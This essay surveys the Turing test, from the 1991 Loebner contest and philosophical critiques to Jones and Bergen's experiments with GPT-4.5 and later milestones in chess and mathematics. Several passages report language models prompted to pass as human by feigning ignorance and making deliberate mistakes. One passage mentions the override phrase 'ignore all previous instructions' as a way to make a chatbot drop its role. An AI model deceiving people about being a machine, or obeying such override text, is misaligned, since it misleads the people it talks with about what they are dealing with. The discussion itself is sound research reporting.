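The Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first public competition based on the test on November 8, 1991. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, had offered $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test and a smaller prize every year for the best entry. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees, wrote the fullest account of the event.

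The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass the test as Turing described it, so it added two restrictions. Judges could discuss only one topic with each program or human player, and they had to talk as they would with any stranger, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computers. At the interviews, applicants chatted with ELIZA on a laptop that wasn't connected to anything. Seibel reports that more than half said they had been talking to a person.

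The committee had planned on four human players, but some of the rented computers failed, so only two people could take part, along with six programs. The organizers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet the reporters' deadlines. Judges each ranked the eight players from least to most human and drew a line between the players they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

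The two humans came out on top in the average rankings. But the judges took a program for a person in eight of their sixty verdicts on programs, and five of the eight went to Joseph Weintraub's entry, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Colby's entry, which discussed problems in relationships, fooled two judges, and a program that imitated a seven-year-old fooled one. Three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast, was a machine. One of them explained that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. (Seibel puts the number at two, as does Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organized the contest.)

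Weintraub's program mostly used ELIZA's methods. When a judge remarked on the weather and asked for a joke, it produced a cliché about the weather and then asked why the judge needed to say so. Such a reply would have obviously failed in a conversation about Burgundy wine, but the program's topic was "whimsical" conversation, which is a style rather than a subject, so nonsensical replies fit. Shieber considered this topic an elegant way around the rules, much like PARRY's, and thought Weintraub deserved to win.

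The ban on trickery also protected the programs. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, Weintraub suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade.

The scoring may also have helped programs pass as human. The organizers had told the judges that at least two players were human, and after the breakdown only two were. A judge who took Clay, one of those two, for a machine therefore had to call at least one program human to reach two. Epstein replied that the instructions could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above one or both of the humans.

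Someone who read Turing's forecast carelessly could conclude that Weintraub had met it nine years early, since half the judges were wrong after seven minutes. Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, threatened to sue on the committee's behalf, and Weintraub apparently dropped the claim.

Dennett defended the test but criticized easy versions of it. He warned in 1985 that restricting what judges may ask leads people to badly overestimate programs. In The Computer Museum's *Turing Test Round One* (1991), he wrote that a machine that passed without restrictions would be "in every theoretically interesting sense, a thinking thing". He described the Loebner contest as a "dumbed down" version in a foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009). His defense is fair, because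 the Boston results came from polite seven-minute conversations on one topic, which Turing never proposed as a test.

The 1992 contest kept the restrictions, with topics such as pets, cooking and bad marriages, and several judges again mistook a program for a person (Education Week, 1993). In October 2001, just after the fifty years in Turing's prediction had passed, the contest moved to London's Science Museum, where the programs failed to fool the judges (de Aenlle, 2001, *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*).

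### Block's look-up machine

Dennett assumes in his defense that a hard enough conversation would prove intelligence. Ned Block, a philosopher at MIT, had denied this in 1981. Block first tried to improve the test by removing the human judges, who may reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd or accept a stupid one because they are gullible. In his version, a machine must be able to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. He then described an unintelligent machine that would meet this condition.

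Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. A very large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every conversation in which the second speaker makes sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the conversations that begin with it and types the second line. After the judge's next remark, it picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth.

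The machine always replies sensibly, but all it does is look up replies. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies belonged to the programmers. It is a larger version of the recording that Turing had dismissed, with enough stored replies to survive cross-examination. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

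Block's example refutes the claim that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity for sensible conversation, even though nobody could build the machine. By his own rough estimate, it would have to store about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. As Block argues, the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence and a definition must hold in every possible case.

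Block's objection weakens the test much less as evidence. Any real machine that survived an hour of hard questioning would have to be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers has far too little room to store them. Block also suggested a more practical machine that would combine a modest stock of stored replies with tricks like ELIZA's. He thought it might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening during a long test. The Boston contest makes this easier to believe, at least for short conversations.

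Some defenders would amend the definition to exclude machines that rely on a search that grows exponentially. Newell and Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avoid such searches. Block replies that adding this condition concedes his point that the inner workings matter. A later paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this and argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes.

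### Seagulls and robots

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepted the claim that Block rejected, that a machine that passed the test would certainly be intelligent. But he argued that only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass. French imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide to certify that something can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds fail this test, and perhaps even seagulls from other islands do. The philosophers are testing whether something flies like a local seagull, and French thought the Turing test similarly tested whether a machine thinks like a human being from the judge's own culture.

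French's evidence was a set of "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on associations that people pick up without noticing. For example, the interrogator might ask the players to rate "Flugblogs" from 0 to 10 as a name for a breakfast cereal, or to rate dry leaves as hiding places. Other questions are about "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear or as a glamorous film star's surname. Most people would find it a good name for the bear, because it recalls "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling, but a terrible one for the star. The interrogator puts such questions to a sample of people beforehand, then to both players, and identifies as human the player whose answers are closer to the sample's average. French argued that nobody could ban these questions, because any question worth asking about analogies or categories draws on the same associations.

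Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could find the associations in text. His program used a search engine to measure how often words occurred together across some 350 million web pages, and gave humanlike answers to a sample of French's questions. French and a co-author objected in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program failed even on simple questions of this kind, because it ignored context and how the words were related. That is a good objection to Turney's program, but it doesn't rule out a better method that could learn more from the same text.

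The test may be nearly impossible to pass with French's interrogator, who arrives with survey results, and fairly easy with the Boston judges. A report that a machine has passed therefore means little without details of the judges, the questions and the time allowed. French suggested treating the length of the questioning as a variable.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, thought that typed conversation left out too much. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must talk and do everything else people can do with objects and each other, so that nobody can tell its performance from a person's. Harnad compared a machine that knows only words to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary alone, where each meaningless word leads only to others. He argued that at least some words have to get their meaning from contact with things. He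 called this the symbol grounding problem, and doubted that a machine could keep talking coherently about the world from "hearsay". Language models that learned from text alone are evidence against that prediction, though not against including physical abilities in a test.

Harnad also believed that the robot test avoided Searle's objection. A man can follow a program's rules without understanding Chinese, but to do everything a seeing robot does, he would also have to do the work of its sensors, and then he would be seeing. Searle didn't accept this, and thought that adding a camera changed nothing. Harnad admitted that even his test could not prove that a robot has a mind. He claimed only that people have no better evidence about one another's minds.

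If French was right, the robot is unnecessary, because a strict enough typed conversation would already test for a human body. He imagined someone exactly like other people except for having eyes on their knees. Cycling, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded hallway would be so different for this person that their answers to typed questions would reveal the difference. French considered this sensitivity to the body a defect in the test, since the position of the eyes has little to do with intelligence.

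### A bad goal for the field

Other critics mainly questioned whether researchers should be trying to pass the test. Shieber compared the Loebner Prize with the Kremer Prize, which a British industrialist established in 1959 for human-powered flight around a half-mile figure-eight course. A team won it in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. The prize worked because scientists already understood flight and the task was just out of reach. Shieber imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight beginning in 1492. The first winner has springs on his shoes, so everybody else builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the committee announces that there has been little progress. Epstein had said much the same about conversational programs after the Boston contest.

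Shieber thought the full test was far too hard for a prize, and that any version easy enough for programs of the time would reward tricks. He preferred a prize for discoveries, with a committee to judge their importance. Dennett told him that the contest might at least teach people something about social psychology, but Shieber replied that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment. Shieber was largely right about where progress would come from, since today's conversational systems grew out of research on neural networks and text prediction rather than from Loebner entries.

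Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford went further and blamed the test itself for harming AI. The test was still influential in 1993, when a textbook by Matt Ginsberg defined the field as the attempt to build a physical symbol system that could reliably pass it. Hayes and Ford objected first that the test is a badly designed experiment, because success means only that a judge failed to detect a difference, and it is always possible that a more observant judge would have found one. Their complaint that the test can't measure partial progress is less convincing, since the share of wrong guesses is a crude measure of progress, and Turing stated his forecast in those terms.

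Hayes and Ford's better argument is that researchers who tried to win the game would produce "an artificial con artist". To win, a machine must hide any ability that people lack and watch constantly for remarks that might give it away. One Loebner winner was programmed to make typing errors and correct them at human speed.

Like French, they used flight as an analogy. For centuries inventors attached beaks and feathers to their machines, which was reasonable when nobody knew how birds flew. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on lift, stability and control as separate problems. This is a good argument against using Turing's test as a research goal, but Turing could have agreed with it, since he never claimed that a thinking machine must resemble a person.

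Hayes and Ford thought that imitating humans was the wrong goal and had made real successes look like failures. Critics called expert systems "brittle" because they worked only in their own subject, although nobody complains that a camera only takes pictures. Hayes and Ford looked forward to owning several "idiot savants" that would mow the lawn and prepare their taxes. They added that a humanlike program would be nearly useless because there were already plenty of humans. The popularity of chatbots casts doubt on this, though people also use them for tasks that would quickly reveal them as machines in Turing's game, such as summarizing a long report in seconds.

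## Do language models pass the Turing test?

In June 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman won a contest at the Royal Society in London by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. It convinced ten of the thirty judges that it was human after five-minute chats, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. The organizers had set the pass mark at 30%, so the University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that a program had passed the test for the first time.

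The 30% figure came from Turing's forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this forecast was separate from his criterion. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a blog post on a Harvard site, objected that a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance, and most of Goostman's judges had not been fooled. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported that critics also complained that the persona masked odd answers. A foreign child can misunderstand a question without seeming like a machine, much as the paranoid patient simulated by PARRY could.

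### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Language models later did much better in a stricter game, Turing's version, which lets the judge compare the machine with a real person. Most early studies of them used a two-player version, in which the judge can compare the machine only with an idea of how people talk. In the largest of these studies, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and then guessed which it was. They were right in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a bot, according to *Who are you?*. When researchers tried Turing's version with older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

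Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released the first results of their three-player experiment in 2025. The final version is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 psychology students from their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human "witness" who tries to be recognized as human. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with the person and one with the machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. The machines' replies arrived after a short delay that depended on their length, so that speed would not give them away. The interrogator then judged which one was human, rated their confidence and explained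 the choice.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each with two sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. The longer set added the persona of a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also tested a copy of ELIZA and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that received only the basic instructions. The table gives the share of rounds in which interrogators chose each system as the human.

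| System | Students | Online volunteers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passes if its score is not reliably below 50%, the level of chance. A machine would also pass under this rule if the interrogators weren't trying, but ELIZA's low score shows that they could tell a machine from a person when the difference was large enough. The students were harder to fool than the online volunteers, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life, but they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in more than two-thirds of rounds.

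A score above 50% means interrogators did worse than chance. Against GPT-4.5 with its persona, they identified the real person only 27% of the time, far below the 70% in Turing's forecast. Both newer models beat his forecast even without a persona. ELIZA came within three points of the forecast with the online volunteers, so the forecast would be a poor pass mark.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that, by the test's logic, 50% is the best possible score, since a machine cannot be more human than a human. Jones and Bergen answer that people also vary in how human they seem in a chat, and that a machine can match the interrogator's expectations better than most people. Both points are fair. An interrogator who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time, so its messages did differ from people's in some way that interrogators noticed and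 misread. Nobody told them after each round whether they had been right, so they had no chance to discover their mistake. Llama's 56% is closer to the ordinary meaning of "indistinguishable".

### Hiding knowledge

Turing's sample questions were about poetry, chess and arithmetic. Interrogators in San Diego tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation.

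Ignorance was one of the best clues that a witness was human. Interrogators who chose a witness because it didn't know something "that any AI should know" tended to be right. Language models are trained on text about nearly every subject, so a model can reveal itself by correctly answering a question that would stump an ordinary student. To pass, it has to pretend not to know. Turing had foreseen deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and Hayes and Ford had complained in 1995 that the test rewarded this kind of deceit. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing what they knew.

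Questions about human experience were among the least useful for telling people from models, probably because the models' training text is full of descriptions of things like being in love or feeling the wind on your face. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a trick for making a chatbot drop its role. The rules of the 1991 Loebner contest would have forbidden both. Few interrogators tried these methods, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may simply have been better at the game.

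### Longer games

The median five-minute game contained only eight messages, so Jones and Bergen ran a second experiment in which 205 online volunteers had to keep talking for fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models passed again. Llama had scored 65% with online volunteers in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped the interrogators slightly, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

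Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen expected a model to fail in Finnish, because there is much less Finnish than English to train on and because everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), they report an experiment in which 36 judges each put written questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2 and saw the two answers together. The judges' final verdicts on which respondent was human were right in 17 cases, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. They cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only two.

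These games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but a typical judge asked only about five questions, so the questioning was not thorough. The experimenters also told the model how long to make each answer to match the human's. The 36 verdicts are too few to rule out that Finnish judges have a modest ability to spot the machine. The experiment is still useful evidence that the result does not depend on English or on American judges.

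Specialist experience may help judges more than extra time. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French had predicted that a machine without a body would fail in this sort of way, but most of the interrogators in San Diego were not equipped to look for it.

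In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) tested imitation more broadly by comparing 37 AI systems with people on six tasks, including conversation, word association, describing images and estimating colors. They collected verdicts from 1,916 human judges and describe the gap between humans and machines as narrowing. Using machines as judges may not help much in detecting AI. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on a study in which seven chatbots acted as judges and caught only three AI participants in 98 tests.

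The most obvious gap in this evidence is the lack of expert judges. In San Diego, people who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than others, but Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts and suggest that future studies should. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) uses two terms from Dennett to distinguish "friendly conversation" with an ordinary person from "aggressive probing" by an expert in AI. The San Diego games were mostly friendly conversation, since they included so much small talk.

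### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the terms in *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the loser gives $20,000 to a foundation the winner chooses. They agreed on detailed rules, set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), to avoid the kind of dispute that later followed Goostman's win.

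In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people by text. Each judge spends two hours with each player, for a total of 24 hours, and a full session includes at least three trials. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four players from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people. A committee of three chooses the judges and the human players. Kurzweil and Kapor can each sit on it or name someone else, and those two members pick the third.

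When Goostman's supporters claimed victory in 2014, Kurzweil found the program lacking and predicted a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85% chance that a computer would win Kurzweil's bet for him in time. The bet's public record still showed no winner in April 2026. That September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that Kurzweil stood by his old forecast of about 2029.

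Jones and Bergen's results can't settle the bet, because the rules require a session run by the committee, but they make Kurzweil's side look stronger than it did in 2002. Jones and Bergen found no sign that interrogators who exchanged more messages in the fifteen-minute games did better. But in two hours a judge can return to earlier topics, check a life story for contradictions and try the known tricks for making a chatbot drop its role. Kapor has good reason to ask for judges who know those tricks, and no published result shows how a current model would do against such judges for two hours.

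### The Feigenbaum test

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, thought the Turing test mostly examined breadth. A machine as good as Einstein at physics would fail the test if it handled ordinary language badly. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), he proposed a test of depth instead.

The organizers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field the computer competes with a member of the US National Academies, the country's most prestigious scientific bodies. Another member from the same field acts as judge, setting problems and asking for explanations and theories as they would with a colleague. The players may stick to the technical language of the field, so small talk doesn't decide the result. The computer meets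 the challenge if the judge in at least one of the three fields can't reliably tell it from the human.

Feigenbaum's test is a much harder test of reasoning than the San Diego experiment, where the judges were students and paid volunteers. It is also lenient in some ways, since a computer can fail in two of the three fields and still pass. Models that can solve Olympiad problems and write out the proofs may well be able to match an academician in at least one field, but Feigenbaum's judges would ask for more than solutions to set problems. Only a controlled trial with such judges would provide direct evidence of whether a model can pass.

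A present-day model might fail Feigenbaum's test because it knows too much. If a judge in astrophysics asked about molecular biology, a fluent answer would be suspicious. Feigenbaum recognized a more general form of this problem when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to tell from the human expert, because it would offer solutions and theories that no person had yet reached. His test therefore works only for machines close to the level of the best humans. To pass, a machine well above that level would have to hide its ability, as GPT-4.5 did when it played a teenager with no interest in showing off.

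### Imitation and intelligence

If Turing's condition is that an average interrogator can't reliably pick out the machine, language models have met it in short conversations. Turing did not require expert judges or long interviews, so it would be unfair to attribute those requirements to him. Rapaport objects that the Turing test is a family of similar tests, and that it is better to ask whether a system passes many of them with many judges. By that standard, the evidence is good but still fairly narrow.

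GPT-4.5 scored half as well without the persona, so some of the credit might seem to belong to the people who wrote it. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a chatbot with none would say it was an AI. They still think it matters that the models had to be told how to seem human. The Finnish experiment largely removes this worry for a newer model, because Segersven and Henttonen had the model itself write the instructions. The instructions it produced were to seem ordinary rather than intelligent or helpful, to forget details, to dodge some questions, and to avoid lists and well-balanced arguments.

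Weak judging explains part of the result. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* dismisses a pass of this kind as success at a very simple version of the test in which people do badly. The San Diego interrogators had no practice and nothing to gain from being right. Nearly a quarter of them mistook ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, for a human in the rounds where they met it. Many did so because they were comparing it with the polite chatbots they knew and thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

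The scores are the best reason to doubt that the test measures intelligence. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although GPT-4o could translate, write programs and explain a legal contract, while ELIZA could only rearrange what people typed. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when it adopted a persona, which made it no more intelligent. A low score is therefore almost no evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, as Turing recognized.

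A high score is better evidence, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person about half the time, and ELIZA's tricks were not enough for that. It shows that a model can follow a conversation, stay in character and guess what a stranger will find natural, which no program could do in the 1990s. But a pass shows little about reasoning or learning when hardly anyone asks a hard question. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures humanlikeness, and most experts seem to agree. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that few researchers take a pass as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. *Communications of the ACM* reports that speakers at a London meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper called the test a poor measure of today's systems.

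The public paid little attention to GPT-4.5's result. Goostman's much weaker result had made national news in Britain, but GPT-4.5's "barely made the news", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* in November 2025. Jones and Bergen's final paper appeared the following May in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, one of the best-known scientific journals. The Week covered it in *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026), under the heading "Under the Radar".

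## Which achievements were expected to mark real machine intelligence, and what happened when they came?

Turing's game was one way to recognize an intelligent machine. Another was to pick a difficult human achievement, such as winning the world chess championship, and wait for a machine to match it. This is usually easier to judge than a conversation. But an achievement is evidence of general intelligence only if no narrow program could manage it, and researchers had to guess which achievements met that condition.

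Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four famous forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

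These forecasts were based on a handful of early programs, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. One proved theorems, one designed small electric motors, and one played decent checkers. Simon and Newell added that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. This was their only forecast about general intelligence and the only one without a date.

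The forecast about psychology was wrong. Some psychologists do write their theories as programs, as Newell did with Soar, but most don't.

In the 1988 address that listed seven requirements for an intelligent system, Raj Reddy also set six "grand challenges" for the field: a world champion chess machine, mathematical discovery, the translating telephone, the accident avoiding car, self-organizing systems (which would learn from textbooks or by watching people), and self-replicating systems. The foundation of the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had already funded prizes for the first two.

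### Chess

The Fredkin chess prize had three levels. Ken Thompson and Joseph Condon of Bell Laboratories received $5,000 for the first program to earn a master's rating in tournaments, as Amarel reported in *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery* (1984). Five Carnegie Mellon graduate students won $10,000 in 1989 for Deep Thought, the first machine to reach international master level, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The third level offered $100,000 for beating the world champion.

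Some people thought that beating every human at chess would take something close to a human mind. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought that programs that could do it would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might say they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and look at it from above, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to chess.

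IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, and its designers describe how it worked in *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). A chess program looks ahead by building a tree, in which each legal move leads to a new position and each reply to another. The tree soon becomes too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth, scores the positions there, and works backward to find the move with the best result against the opponent's best replies.

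In Deep Blue, one processor searched the first levels of the tree of possible moves and passed positions to 29 others, which searched a few levels deeper. They then passed positions to 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess. Each chip could examine at least two million positions a second, and during the match the machine averaged 126 million a second in its longer searches. In three minutes it could check every line of play to a depth of about twelve moves, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed the most forcing lines further. The chips scored positions using about 8,000 features, such as king safety. The team had designed and tuned these features with a grandmaster's advice.

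Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of the next year improving how the machine scored positions. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Its three designers shared the Fredkin Prize, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

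Deep Blue was an extremely narrow system. After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it could not answer the simplest questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. (It can't, because bishops move diagonally.) Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, since Kasparov had won by stepping back, finding the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. Kasparov's loss in the 1997 rematch made that example less convincing.

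Experts had already begun to argue about whether Deep Blue was thinking. Simon told a reporter in 1996 that it was, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He admitted he had expected success to come from choosing which moves to consider, as a grandmaster does, and not from brute force, but pointed out that Deep Blue also discarded useless lines. John Searle answered that building a machine that beats people at chess is no more important than building a pocket calculator.

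Hofstadter said in the same article, "I used to think chess required thought." He had concluded that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as an airplane can fly without flapping its wings. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies. McDermott had been surprised too, because he had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

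Hofstadter had a good reason to change his mind. He had predicted that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have many other abilities, and Deep Blue had none of them. The match refuted his belief that the best chess requires general intelligence. Even so, people often cite his reaction as a case of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it.

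Later programs used more general methods. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, by playing against itself, though it was still limited to board games. Unlike Deep Blue, chatbots could talk about poetry and explain how bishops move well before they were good at chess. When several of them played a tournament in August 2025, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated that the winner, OpenAI's o3, played at about the level of an ordinary club player.

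Hofstadter was still unimpressed in 2007, when he said that a car that had driven itself across the desert was closer to a thermostat than to a human mind. Language models changed his view. In a 2023 interview, Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, he named Deep Blue, Go programs, machine translation and chatbots as steps in the collapse of his "most core beliefs", and thought the newest systems were probably thinking to some degree. He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind. In June 2025 he told Horgan, for *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), that he was still very frightened. Around 1993 he had written an essay on humanity's successors called "Who will be we, in 2493?", and he was now thinking of changing the year to 2033.

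### Mathematical discovery

An important theorem has no exact definition, unlike a win at chess, so the Fredkin Foundation asked mathematicians to work out the rules for its second large prize, the Leibniz Prize. The American Mathematical Society later administered the prize. According to the society's page *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*, the result had to be good enough for a major mathematical award, perhaps even a Fields Medal, and the computer had to be more than a "mere auxiliary". It would be enough for the computer to contribute a new technique or a useful definition, or to suggest an interesting intermediate result. Reddy had hoped that a successor to AM, a 1970s program by Douglas Lenat that rediscovered prime numbers, might win. The page lists no winner, and the prize's funding has since ended.

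Two earlier results each met part of Simon and Newell's forecast. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved an important theorem, that four colors are enough for any flat map, but they devised the argument themselves and used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune searched for about eight days and found, by itself, a proof about which equations define a system of logic. Mathematicians had sought this proof since the 1930s, but few outside the subject considered the theorem important.

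AI systems met both conditions in late 2026. In October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles other central problems that follow from the conjecture, including the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around. People had settled the three-dimensional case the year before, and the new proof covers every dimension.

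The following month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most famous open problem in their subject. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger but are irregularly spaced. A known formula estimates how many primes there are below any given number, and the hypothesis sets a very tight limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count.

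Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Experts still had to check that the theorem in the code was the Riemann Hypothesis, as Yates noted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), and they did so within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had matched its theorem to the standard statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

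By Alpöge's account, summarized in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's contribution would have met the Leibniz Prize's condition about the computer's role. The local smoothing proof, which came 59 years after Simon and Newell's deadline, is a clearer case of what they forecast, since OpenAI credits it to the models.

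The methods behind the recent proofs were much more general than Deep Blue's. Claude belongs to a family of language models that people also use to write software, translate and draft letters. Hofstadter's guess about chess fits mathematics better, because the machines that solved the famous problems can also talk about poetry. McCune's program shows that a machine doesn't have to be general to solve such a problem, and a future narrow program might do as well. Still, because the recent systems are more general, their proofs are better evidence of general intelligence than the chess match was.

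### The telephone, the textbook and the factory

Reddy's translating telephone would let a Japanese speaker and an English speaker converse in real time. He thought it would have to recognize spontaneous speech with an almost unlimited vocabulary, cope with ambiguity, and answer in a natural voice. Researchers in Japan, Germany and the United States demonstrated such calls in January 1993, but the callers could talk only about registering for a conference.

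By 2025, ordinary users could have such conversations on most subjects. That year, Google added speech translation between English and Spanish to its video calls, in a voice resembling the speaker's. Meta's SeamlessM4T, described in *Nature* in January 2025, can translate speech from about a hundred languages into speech in 36. These systems meet the 1988 challenge for widely spoken languages. *Grand Challenges of AI* (Reddy, 2019) had already set a harder one, translating speech between any two of the top hundred languages with less than 5% error. No published results show that any system can do that.

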